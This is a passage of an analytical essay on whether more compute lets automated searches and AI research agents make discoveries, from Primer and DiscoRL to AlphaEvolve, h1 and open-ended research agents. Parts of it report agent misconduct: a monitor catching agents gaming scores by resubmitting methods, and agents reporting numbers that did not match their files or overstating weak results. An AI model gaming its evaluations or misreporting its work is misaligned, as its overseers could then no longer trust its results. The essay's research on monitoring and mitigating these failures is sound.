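Later searches at Google started from good methods instead. Primer (2021) began with the Transformer and varied the low-level operations that define it. Its two main changes were squaring the output of a common activation function and adding a small convolution that mixes information from neighbouring tokens. Google reported that Primer needed a quarter of the Transformer's training compute at 500 million parameters and about a third at 1.9 billion. Other developers have adopted the squared activation, including Nvidia in its Nemotron-4 models.

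The optimiser Lion (2023) came from a search that started with AdamW. If *g* is the gradient, which indicates how changing each parameter θ would affect the error, and *m* is a running average of past gradients, each step of Lion is

*c* = 0.9 *m* + 0.1 *g*

θ ← θ − η (sign(*c*) + λθ)

*m* ← 0.99 *m* + 0.01 *g*

where η is the learning rate and λ keeps the parameters small. Taking the sign means that every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. Lion also stores one running average where AdamW stores two, which saves memory. Google's researchers tested promising programs on larger tasks as the search went on, and then simplified the winner by hand. They reported savings of up to fivefold in training some image models. But Lion roughly matched AdamW in the later comparison of eleven optimisers on language models, and people had already tried optimisers that combined signs with running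 averages.

### How DiscoRL learned a learning rule

The usual rules of reinforcement learning specify what an agent predicts and how it uses those predictions. For example, many agents predict a value, the total reward they can expect from a situation, and then become more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced much of this with a neural network called the meta-network. Their agents produce a policy (the probability of each action) and additional predictions with no assigned meaning.

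Learning takes place in two loops. In the inner loop, an agent with parameters θ plays a game. The meta-network, with parameters φ, takes in the agent's predictions and the rewards it received, and defines a loss *L*_φ that the agent should reduce:

θ′ = θ − α ∇*L*_φ(θ)

Here α is the size of the step. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first its instructions are useless.

The outer loop improves the instructions. It estimates the reward *J* that the agent earns after learning, and works backwards through the inner loop to find how a change in φ would have affected it:

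d*J*/dφ = d*J*/dθ′ × dθ′/dφ

This is the meta-gradient. For example, suppose the rule has one adjustable number φ and changes the agent's only parameter from 0 to 2φ, and suppose the reward is −(2φ − 3)². The meta-gradient is then −4(2φ − 3). At φ = 0.5 it equals +8, so the outer loop increases φ until it reaches 1.5, where the reward is highest. DiscoRL does the same for all the parameters of a network, averaging over many agents in different games.

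The team learned one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure on a small scale, each agent ran for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it, and the best rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. Oh and colleagues then used Disco57 to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two sets of games not used to discover it. They added those games to the training set to learn a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three more environments, including the dungeon game NetHack. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing rules across the benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used to discover it.

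This is good evidence for the extended argument, because more compute and more varied games produced a better rule. Some of the same researchers had tried a similar approach five years earlier, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020). They learned a rule, including its own alternative to value predictions, entirely from toy environments, but reported only "non-trivial performance" on Atari. The main idea was in place by 2020, and much of the later improvement seems to have come from scaling it.

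People still made many of the choices. They chose the games, set the number of unlabelled predictions allowed, and made the agents neural networks that learn by gradient descent. The agents also kept a conventional prediction of the value of each action. To estimate how a change in an agent would affect its reward, the outer loop used a reinforcement learning method that people had designed, so the search depended on the kind of rule it was meant to replace.

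DiscoRL nevertheless seems to have found something its designers did not put in. Oh and colleagues examined the unlabelled predictions and found that they anticipated large rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be. It is hard to tell how new this is because the rule is a neural network, which nobody can read as an equation. But other researchers can test it because DeepMind released Disco103. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) uses it in cooperative games, which are a harder test of generality than another single-player game because an agent's partner is also learning and the conditions keep changing.

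### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system from 2025, searches over ordinary computer code. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, then scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for further changes. The language model's changes are much more sensible than AutoML-Zero's random edits, so a far larger share of the trials are worth running.

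Automated searches have made real discoveries. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice requires. DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, and that faster code for one operation cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design and compiler output among AlphaEvolve's other uses. All of these problems were already well defined, and a computer can check the answer or measure the speed directly.

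Defining a problem can take longer than searching for the answer. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards to steer the search towards valid solutions. They often realised what they had left out only when they saw the results. With more compute, the search would have found exploitable gaps in a bad evaluator sooner, but people would still have had to recognise that the resulting solutions were not what they wanted.

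The search procedure seems fairly easy to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests that the general design of a language model, a population and an evaluator matters more than the details of DeepMind's version, as someone who accepts the bitter lesson would expect.

*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes another use of AlphaEvolve, a search for algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. The search produced a new variant of regret minimisation, a method in which a player repeatedly shifts towards actions that would have served it better. The variant discounts past regrets by an amount that depends on how much they fluctuate, and it outperformed the best earlier methods. People had already developed several variants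 that discount past regrets, so the search improved a known family of methods.

### Searches for a better linear attention

Several recent searches have tried to improve linear attention, which is cheaper than the Transformer's usual attention on long texts. A standard Transformer keeps information about every earlier token. Linear attention instead compresses it all into a matrix *S* of fixed size. In a version called DeltaNet, each token supplies a key *k*, which works like an address, and a value *v*, the information to store there. The network compares *v* with what the matrix currently returns for that key, and corrects part of the error:

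*S* ← *S* + β (*v* − *S k*) *k*ᵀ

where β controls the size of the correction.

In July 2025 a group of Chinese researchers presented a system called ASI-Arch in a paper titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". They claimed 106 record-setting designs and the first scaling law for scientific discovery. One forum poster, in *ASI-ARCH*, called the paper's tone "pure hype" but thought the system would be a powerful tool for a small team. The current version of the paper has a calmer title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and reports 105 designs.

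Xu and colleagues supplied the tests, a knowledge base drawn from about 100 research papers, and DeltaNet as the starting point. Language models then proposed designs, wrote the code and interpreted the results over 1,773 experiments. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours. In the first tests, which used models of only 20 million parameters, 1,350 of the 1,773 candidates beat DeltaNet. The researchers then tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and the best five at 1.3 billion.

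At that size, the best design averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, against 51.0% for DeltaNet. This small difference could be partly luck. Gated DeltaNet, which researchers generally regard as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points lower than DeltaNet in the same comparison, mostly because it did 6.6 points worse on one set of yes-or-no questions. The five new designs also processed 18–32% fewer tokens per second during training. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet would have done better if it had trained for as long as the new designs did.

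The evidence for the claimed scaling law is even weaker. The number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, and the researchers conclude that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. But the count would also rise linearly if the system learned nothing and every experiment had the same 6% chance of passing a fixed test. It would be more useful to measure how much the best design improves as the search continues.

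Xu and colleagues also asked a language model where the ideas had come from. It traced 51.7% of them to the human literature, 38.2% to the system's analysis of earlier experiments, and 10.1% to neither. For the 105 best designs, the last share was only 6.6%. A language model's judgement of originality isn't very reliable, but this one is consistent with the designs themselves, most of which used familiar components such as gates and convolutions.

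A stronger test came in October 2026 in Liu, An and colleagues' *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, which used 16 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a recent human design. They could change how its memory stored, updated and returned information, but not the network's depth or width, the training data or the optimiser. In 80 rounds they trained 63 candidates of about 150 million parameters each. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took a little under 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the compute used to run the agents.

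The best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), uses a vector alongside GDN2's matrix. The vector returns the same information for every key, while the matrix returns information specific to each one. When their combined prediction is wrong, the network first corrects the vector and then uses the matrix to fit the remaining error. Liu and colleagues gave both designs the same training compute and repeated the comparison at 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Higher is better for the other scores.

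| Test | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on stories | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding planted facts in a text (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The improvement held up when size increased ninefold, which is more than most searches have shown. But its advantage in predicting text shrank, as one would expect from a method that saves about the same share of compute at every scale. Nothing here suggests an improvement like the Transformer, whose advantage grew with size.

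How the search was organised also made a difference. Liu and colleagues gave each agent a different scientific background, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems, and let it keep private notes. The best score on their combined measure was 1.04, compared with 0.54 without the backgrounds and 0.56 without the notes. They ran each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance. The choice of evaluator also changed which architecture the agents discovered. When the search was scored only on text prediction, its best design predicted stories much better than CFDN but did worse on the other three tests in the table.

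### Rewriting the training code

A search over training code can change the architecture, the optimiser and almost anything else that affects training. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the code for training a small copy of GPT-2 and asked for ideas of any kind. A second program turned up to 800 ideas into code and tested them. Each test had 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.5, cut the time needed to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes.

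The best human entry in a public competition on the same task took 2.1 minutes. People had been working on it since 2024, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the search. But the competition also led Keller Jordan and his collaborators to develop a general method, an optimiser called Muon, which adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole instead of treating every number separately. Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. So a small, fixed benchmark can lead to a method that is useful at large scale, though in this case people found it rather than an automated search.

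The models did better at improving GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. They raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course. Their best solution was to remove two of GRPO's refinements, return to a simpler form of policy gradient, and tune the settings carefully. Si and colleagues didn't test whether either result holds for larger models.

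They also tried to train a language model to propose better ideas by rewarding it when its ideas worked. The average idea improved, but the best one did not. At the start, 51 of 128 proposals were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. This counts against the expectation that learning will automatically replace research taste. The reward favoured safe ideas that ran without errors, whereas research benefits more from an occasional idea that is much better than the rest.

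The best-known search of this kind is "autoresearch", which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. An AI agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains it for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. *Auto-research*, a newsletter article by adlrocha, reports that training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. One improvement corrected an oversight by the code's skilled maintainers, who had left one set of parameters without regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on very large values.

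Other researchers have confirmed that the method works and shown how it can get stuck. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested Karpathy's single agent, measuring error as the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Starting from Karpathy's code, the agent lowered the error from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 65 experiments. When it started again from code that a team of agents had already improved to roughly that level, it found nothing worth keeping in 100 attempts. The team found seven more improvements in 93 attempts and reached 0.973. All the experiments used the same test text, so a little of the progress may come from fitting that text.

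Karpathy's starting code already contained the squared activation function from Primer, so an automated search in 2021 helped set the starting point for another in 2026. Clune's process might begin to build on itself in this way, but so far it has accumulated only small improvements to a Transformer.

### Could a search have found the Transformer?

DiscoRL's unlabelled predictions are the strongest candidate for a conceptual discovery, if that means a method that was not already on the list of options. AutoML-Zero's backpropagation would also have qualified if people had not already known it. None of these searches has replaced the family of methods it started with, the way the Transformer replaced the LSTM. But they used little compute by current standards. The CFDN search used about 1/500,000 of the compute of the largest training run in Epoch AI's 2025 data, so its failure to leave the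 DeltaNet family is weak evidence about what a much larger search could do.

The Transformer also built on earlier work more than this comparison suggests. By 2016 the best translation systems were LSTMs with attention added. The Transformer removed the LSTM, let the words of a text attend to one another, and added signals marking each word's position. Researchers had already tried versions of all these ingredients, so a program that started from the translation systems of 2016 could in principle have combined them.

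Some of the changes are hard to find because they help only in combination. Removing the LSTM leaves the model without information about word order, while adding position signals to an LSTM gains little, because it already processes the words in order. A search that keeps only changes that help on their own could reject both. Suppose a search has to make three changes at once and proposes each independently with a probability of one in a thousand. It will try all three together about once in a billion trials. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per trial, that takes about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly twice the largest training run in Epoch's data.

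A search can avoid most of this waste if it can identify why a change failed. In a small example from the history of CFDN, one agent's revision corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved text prediction but worsened the other scores. Another agent looked at this result, reconsidered which memory should absorb the error first, and reversed the order. A search that kept only improvements to the overall score might have discarded the revision without learning anything from it.

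## Do automated researchers built on language models need more than compute?

Automated researchers built on language models can make a lot of progress with compute alone when a computer can reliably score their results. On open-ended questions, where somebody has to judge whether the research is any good, they also need better judgement, which faster chips haven't given them. Nearly all the evidence comes from 2026, and models are improving quickly, so some of the failures may be temporary.

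"More compute" can mean training a stronger language model, letting an existing one work for longer, or giving it more chips for its experiments. Results so far have been much better for the first two than for the third.

### Simple loops and hand-built procedures

The bitter lesson also applies to how people design an automated researcher. A language model needs a program around it, often called a harness, to give it tools and show it results. Developers can build a research procedure into the harness, for instance by having one agent divide a problem into parts for other agents to solve, or they can leave the procedure to the model. If Sutton is right, a hand-built procedure should help at first and matter less as models improve.

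*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests this in theorem proving. Its system, also called h1, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The model edits a proof file, gets the errors after each edit, and can search Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have put into Lean. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the proof fails, a language model summarises what worked and what didn't, and the work continues from the same file until a proof passes or the money runs out. The harness contains no instructions for planning a proof or dividing it up.

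This was enough to match most of the elaborate systems. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition, h1 solved 598 in one attempt each, using the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect maps out the intermediate results that a proof needs and assigns an agent to each. With the same model, four attempts per problem and informal proofs to start from, it solved 597 at $1.47 per problem.

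The closest contest was with MerLean, another hand-designed workflow, on 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam.

| System and model | Theorems proved | Cost per theorem proved |
|---|---|---|
| MerLean with Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | $118 |
| h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | $44 |
| h1 with Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | $49 |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | $26 |

MerLean was slightly ahead when both systems used the same model, but h1 overtook it after a model upgrade. Moalla and colleagues see this as an example of the bitter lesson. However, they didn't run MerLean with the newer models, and they think it would probably have improved too. The better model added four theorems and the workflow added one, but these results don't show that the workflow had stopped being useful.

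In a comparison on 707 problems, specialised systems solved only two that h1 did not solve with a comparable model. One was an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean ran out of time. h1 proved the other after switching to GPT-5.6 Sol.

A simple harness can also perform badly. AxProverBase is another loop with no prescribed strategy, but it rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a budget of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 competition problems and h1 solved 69. Without its tools for searching the library and testing fragments of a proof, h1 solved only 49. Keeping the model from stopping early also helps. On 100 harder algebra problems, Opus 4.8 solved 63 in Anthropic's Claude Code, 73 when Claude Code had h1's tools and instructions, and 83 in h1, which makes the model continue whenever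 a proof fails. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they designed all this by hand. Human ingenuity had moved from the proof strategy to the design of the harness, much as Brooks would have predicted.

*SimpleEvol* provides similar evidence from the design of heuristics, short programs that find good but imperfect answers to hard problems. One example is a rule for choosing which city a travelling salesman should visit next. The model proposes a heuristic, the harness tests it, and the result goes into a history that the model periodically condenses. There is no population of competing programs, as there is in AlphaEvolve. The paper compares this loop with three more elaborate frameworks, scoring how much structure each contains as

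*M* + *K* + log₁₀(1 + *Q*)

where *M* is the number of components that direct the search, *K* is the number of different kinds of request to the model, and *Q* is the total number of requests. It then runs each framework with ten language models and measures how steeply performance rises with the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

| Framework | Built-in structure | Slope, travelling salesman | Slope, delivery routes |
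|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

The order matches the bitter lesson's prediction, but the measure exaggerates the difference. *SimpleEvol* defines performance as roughly 1 divided by the gap between a heuristic's answers and the best known ones. Suppose better models reduce one framework's gap from 20% to 10% and another's from 10% to 5%. Both gaps halve, but performance rises from 5 to 10 for the first and from 10 to 20 for the second, so the second slope is twice as steep. A framework that is better with every model will therefore also seem to gain more from stronger models.

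The direct comparisons are more convincing. SimpleEvol was competitive with the other methods when using weaker models, and ranked first more often with stronger ones. With GPT-5-mini, its gap on 50-city tours was 4.8%, compared with 5.5% for FunSearch and 8.0% for ReEvo. It cost about as much to run as the others. It didn't rank first with every model, and all ten models tested dated from 2025 or earlier. The little structure it had also mattered. In a test with a weak model, the gap rose from 10.0% to 14.6% when the harness no longer kept the best heuristic found so far.

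So simple loops do seem to catch up with hand-built procedures as models improve, provided the loops have good tools, feedback and memory. But both projects began with a reliable evaluator, since Lean can check a proof and a computer can measure the length of a tour.

### Research with a clear score

The AI companies' most impressive figures also come from scored tasks. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster. According to Anthropic's posts, collected by PulseAugur, Claude Opus 4 had made it about three times faster a year earlier, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The models' gain in about a year is large, although Anthropic ran the test on its own models. It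 reports only how long a person takes to make the code four times faster, so we can't tell how far a person would get in a month.

Anthropic researchers and their collaborators published a more detailed test in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and use it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was

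(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

or the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so a method had to improve all of the benchmarks.

It worked for all ten behaviours. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. People submitted ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

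The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike the people, the agents could test and revise their methods. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores contained random error, the best would still appear about 2.6 standard errors better than average.

In a more informative comparison from the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 new searches from the researchers' ideas and let the AI choose the direction of 30 others. The human ideas gave no advantage. This is some of the best evidence for the extended argument, because the searches differed mainly in whether a human or the AI chose the starting point. However, every search began with a review of the same human literature, so the experiment tested the value of one more human idea, not of human knowledge in general.

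People had also chosen the ten behaviours and built the benchmarks, and these choices made a large difference. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A monitor also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

How much does a model gain from working longer on a scored task? Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks. Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100 while working time grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3. But the share of models that were still improving on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. They fitted the scores with curves in which

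*s* / (1 − *s*) is proportional to *t*^κ

where *s* is the score as a fraction and *t* is the working time. Applied to the averages, this gives a κ of about 0.25 to 0.3. At that rate, raising the average from 45 to 90 would take somewhere between 3,000 and 16,000 times as long. This is a crude extrapolation, since averages hide big differences between tasks, but it suggests that letting the same model run longer is a very expensive substitute for a better one.

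Models also differ in how much they gain from extra time. On formal mathematics, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores, which then diverged. Zheng and colleagues found that a rule for stopping unpromising runs could save about a third of the time while lowering the score by only 2–3%. But long runs are sometimes worthwhile, as with one of h1's accepted proofs, which took 95 hours.

A problem with a clear score can still be hard and need new ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a result that Anthropic reported in August 2026. An employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The model didn't prove the conjecture, but it proved that more than 66% of those zeros lie on the line, up from about 42% in the best earlier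 result. It generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and Lean checked a formal version of it. The model seems to have supplied insight that people had lacked, and it could do so partly because a wrong proof can be caught.

### Open-ended research

Most AI research has no automatic checker like Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers shared the questions before the papers were public. For each question, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any other submission. They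 gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help. Their first ideas were good and closely resembled the directions the human authors had taken. But they tested those ideas on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They finished with time left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

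Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader but less detailed study in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. They had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics, at about $9 each. They judged none of the papers good enough for a leading conference. Half relied on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or one model size. A quarter departed from the agent's plan, for example by leaving out experiments.

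Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better hardware would help. One agent, OpenAI's Codex, repeated the eight topics that needed graphics processors, using much faster H100 chips. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the bottleneck is experimental design, not compute.

The result is less decisive than that, because the rerun produced only 24 papers. If their scores varied about as much as Codex's scores from another automatic reviewer, a 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about −0.7 to +0.2. That would rule out a large improvement but not a small one. The rerun also doesn't test the effect of training a better model or letting the agent think for longer, since it changed only the chips for experiments.

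Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, found that compute did help. Their system, The AI Scientist, proposes ideas, runs a tree search over possible experiments, and writes a paper. Papers scored higher when the search was larger and when the underlying model was newer. One likely reason for the different result is that The AI Scientist's harness requires it to run more experiments when it has a larger budget. Codex could decide how many to run, and an agent that plans a small pilot study gains little from a faster chip. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also left much of their budget unspent.

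An automatic reviewer assigned those scores, however, and people were less impressed. Yamada and colleagues picked the three most promising papers and submitted them to a conference workshop that accepted about 70% of submissions. One scored well enough to get in, but the team's own researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

Gusev and Bernal Neira are much more optimistic. They gave groups of agents a field to work on, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked. They estimate that checking the rest would take them months, so nobody yet knows how much of the work is correct, new or interesting.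 Most of it is theory, where an agent can often test a claim by proof or calculation. That may explain why these agents seem to have done better than those in the other studies.

### Insight, execution or evaluation?

A lack of initial insight explains little of this. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study started with much the same ideas as the human authors, and Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when given human ideas. The agents lacked the insight that researchers need halfway through a project, when an experiment has failed and they have to work out what else would settle the question.

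Weak execution explains more, but some agents execute much better than others. Zhang and colleagues found numbers or methods that didn't match the underlying files in 77% of the papers by Kimi Code, 31% of those by Claude Code and 5% of those by Codex. All three worked under the same short guidelines, so better training can probably fix this. But accurate reporting didn't make Codex's research good, because many of its experiments were too small to show anything.

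The contrast between scored and open-ended tasks suggests that evaluation matters as well as compute. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that found successful alignment methods and the agents whose papers the original authors rejected. The tasks differed in several ways, but one of the most important differences was that the first group had a mostly reliable score.

A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. On recent conference papers, Yamada and colleagues' automatic reviewer accepted 83% of those that the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those it had rejected. Suppose that one in a hundred machine-written papers is good, and that a laboratory keeps every paper the reviewer accepts. The share of good papers among them is

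(0.01 × 0.83) / (0.01 × 0.83 + 0.99 × 0.52) ≈ 1.6%

With ten times the compute, the laboratory would produce ten times as many papers, but still only 1.6% of them would be good, so somebody would have to read about 63 papers to find each good one. Search works much better with a Lean checker because the checker accepts essentially no false proofs, so the proofs it keeps are correct even if correct proofs are rare.

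Repeated reviews could help. If papers had to pass ten independent reviews of this quality, about 52% of those that passed would be good, although the reviews would reject about 84% of the good papers. But ten runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they wouldn't be independent. Human peer review isn't much better. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a second committee accepted 48% of the papers that the first had accepted and 17% of those it had rejected. Acceptance rates like these would raise the share of good papers in this example only to 2.8%. Human researchers can manage with such weak review because they discard most of their bad work before anyone reviews it.

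Even a perfect checker only tests what somebody wrote down. Moalla and colleagues' system "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago. Its proof was valid, but the person who put the conjecture into Lean had left out a condition. That mistake was obvious, but others may not be. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work on them could look compelling and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. More compute would produce more of this work without providing a better way to find the errors.

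A missing evaluator is also only part of the explanation. Kirgis and colleagues' agents sent their papers to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Their failure to make good use of helpful feedback is closer to a lack of research taste.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that an agent can learn that taste, in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. They removed a figure from a published paper and gave an agent an hour and a fraction of one graphics processor to reproduce the result. The agent usually had to design a smaller experiment that still tested the same claim. This work can't be scored exactly, so a language model wrote marking criteria for each task, such as whether the experiment really tested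 what the paper described, and another model marked the agent's work. They used these marks to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the research and leaves the programming to Codex.

On science papers outside its training set, Faraday scored about 8% higher than Codex working alone, even though Codex runs on a model that is probably far larger. Before training, Faraday's 27-billion-parameter model did worse in the same harness with the same access to Codex, so the training made the difference. The judge also used Codex and could have had blind spots, but human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge rated it higher.

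Falck and colleagues improved an agent's scientific judgement the way the bitter lesson recommends, by training it on many examples instead of writing a better procedure. The gain is modest, and reproducing a known result is easier than finding a question worth asking. But if this keeps working, more compute for learning and enough research to learn from might provide much of what automated researchers need beyond today's compute.

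People have done nearly all of that research so far. Falck and colleagues drew their tasks from 100 well-known papers. Moalla and colleagues' system depends on Mathlib, and Zhang and colleagues gave their agents guidelines condensed from experienced scientists' advice. All these agents also run on language models trained on human papers and code. The studies therefore test whether compute can build on insight that people have already written down, not whether it can replace human insight from the beginning.

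### Who chooses the problems?

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Fortune (2026) adds that experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

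All of these figures come from OpenAI itself, but the company expects overall progress to speed up less than the individual measures suggest. It also says that "people still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

That division of labour limits how much agents can accelerate research. Suppose people spend a fraction *h* of a project choosing the problem and judging the results, and agents do everything else *k* times faster. The whole project then goes

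1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times faster. If *h* is a fifth and *k* is 52, as in Anthropic's coding test, the project speeds up about 4.6-fold. With infinitely fast agents it would still speed up only fivefold. In practice the human share might grow, because faster agents produce more results for people to judge. Gusev and Bernal Neira's backlog is an example.

Companies therefore have a strong reason to automate judgement as well. Anthropic looked at sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. By its account, Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the human choice 64% of the time, up from 22% for its models in 2024. Because Anthropic chose cases where the person had gone wrong, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers overall, but the selection can't easily explain the improvement between models. The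 test also didn't measure whether the models can decide which projects are worth doing.
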